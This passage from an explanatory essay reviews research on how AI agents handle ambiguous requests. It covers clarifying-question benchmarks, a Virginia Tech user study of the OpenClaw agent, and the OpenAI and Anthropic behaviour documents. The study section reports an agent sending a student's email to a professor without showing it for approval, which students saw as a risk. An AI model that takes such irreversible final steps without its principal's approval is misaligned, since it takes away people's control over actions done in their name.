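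GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on the questions about requirements and producing software that passed every check in 67% of jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84% and 63% on the same measures. With about five questions per job, a model that scores 87.5% could still misunderstand something in many jobs, and one misunderstanding can be enough to fail. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also delivered working software more often. But stronger models are probably better at both, so this doesn't show how much good questions help.

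### Looking around first

*Ambig-SWE* also contains some evidence about starting with work that the likely goals share. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked straight away, sometimes about things that were in the code. By one measure, Claude Sonnet 4 gained about as much information from an average of 4.0 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.0, so reading the code first saved the simulated person from answering two questions.

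This comparison isn't a clean test, because the models differ in many ways besides the order in which they explore and ask. A better test would give one model the same vague requests under different instructions, telling it to guess at once, ask at once, or do only reversible work that the likely goals share before asking. Researchers could then measure the time taken and count the questions and the changes that somebody had to undo. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of the order in which a model explores and asks.

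An agent can also explore for too long. In the July tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT-5.1 solved 72% of software problems from a complete request, but none when the simulated person switched tasks twice. It often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message. Fewer than 4 in 100 calls ran or changed any code, and the rest were for searching and reading. Reading the project helps with every version of "clean up", but the agent eventually has to ask or choose.

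### Students who let an agent send an email

Most of these benchmarks use simulated people, but Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Each student did five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes and rated the agent after each one, from 1 to 5:

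| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a risk. Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. They also wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any of the four other tasks. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

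Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", where the agent does the job well enough but the person regrets that it acted without their approval. A milder form appeared when the agent saved the schedule as a file. This surprised eight students, although the file did no harm and was easy to delete.

The assignment check suggests that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve each step. Submitting the wrong file could lose a student marks, but the agent only recommended a file and left the student to submit it. In the email task, the agent took the final step itself by sending the message to another person.

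However, the students also rated the email as the task the agent did least well. Poor writing might account for some of the lost trust, though it explains the demand for approval less easily. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, when the agent was still new to them. The study didn't include a version of OpenClaw that showed a draft first, so it couldn't measure how much trust a preview would have saved. Pochampally and colleagues identified regret from written comments rather than measuring it on a scale.

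The documents were also fictional, and the email went to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues expect people to object more strongly when the consequences are real. That seems likely, but we can't tell from 20 students in one department how strongly most people would react.

The students wanted an email to the professor, and the agent wrote one. They objected because the agent took a step they hadn't approved towards a goal they had chosen, which better goal recognition wouldn't have prevented. An agent may therefore need permission for a step even when it is certain of the goal. Like the robot experiments on trust, the study tests something slightly different from help towards a goal the person hasn't chosen.

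### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but these documents aren't evidence of how the models actually behave.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should follow the intention behind a request as well as its wording. If the request is unclear, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, much like the comparison behind Horvitz's threshold. When a wrong guess would do little harm, the model can make a sensible attempt and state its assumptions. The September 2025 version added that agents should stay within the scope the person has agreed to, limit side effects the person might not want, and keep the person informed about them.

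Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has similar rules. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for a way to ask a person its question, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

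While the programmer is at lunch, an assistant following this rule would read the code, run the tests, leave a question about the unused files, and delete nothing until the programmer answers. The rule favours reversible work, which includes more than the work the likely goals share. Reformatting a copy of the project is easy to reverse, but the effort is wasted if the programmer wanted something else.

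Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in only 23% of the office sessions. It came out in September 2025, before this version of the constitution, so its low rate isn't evidence of whether models trained on the newer rules follow them.
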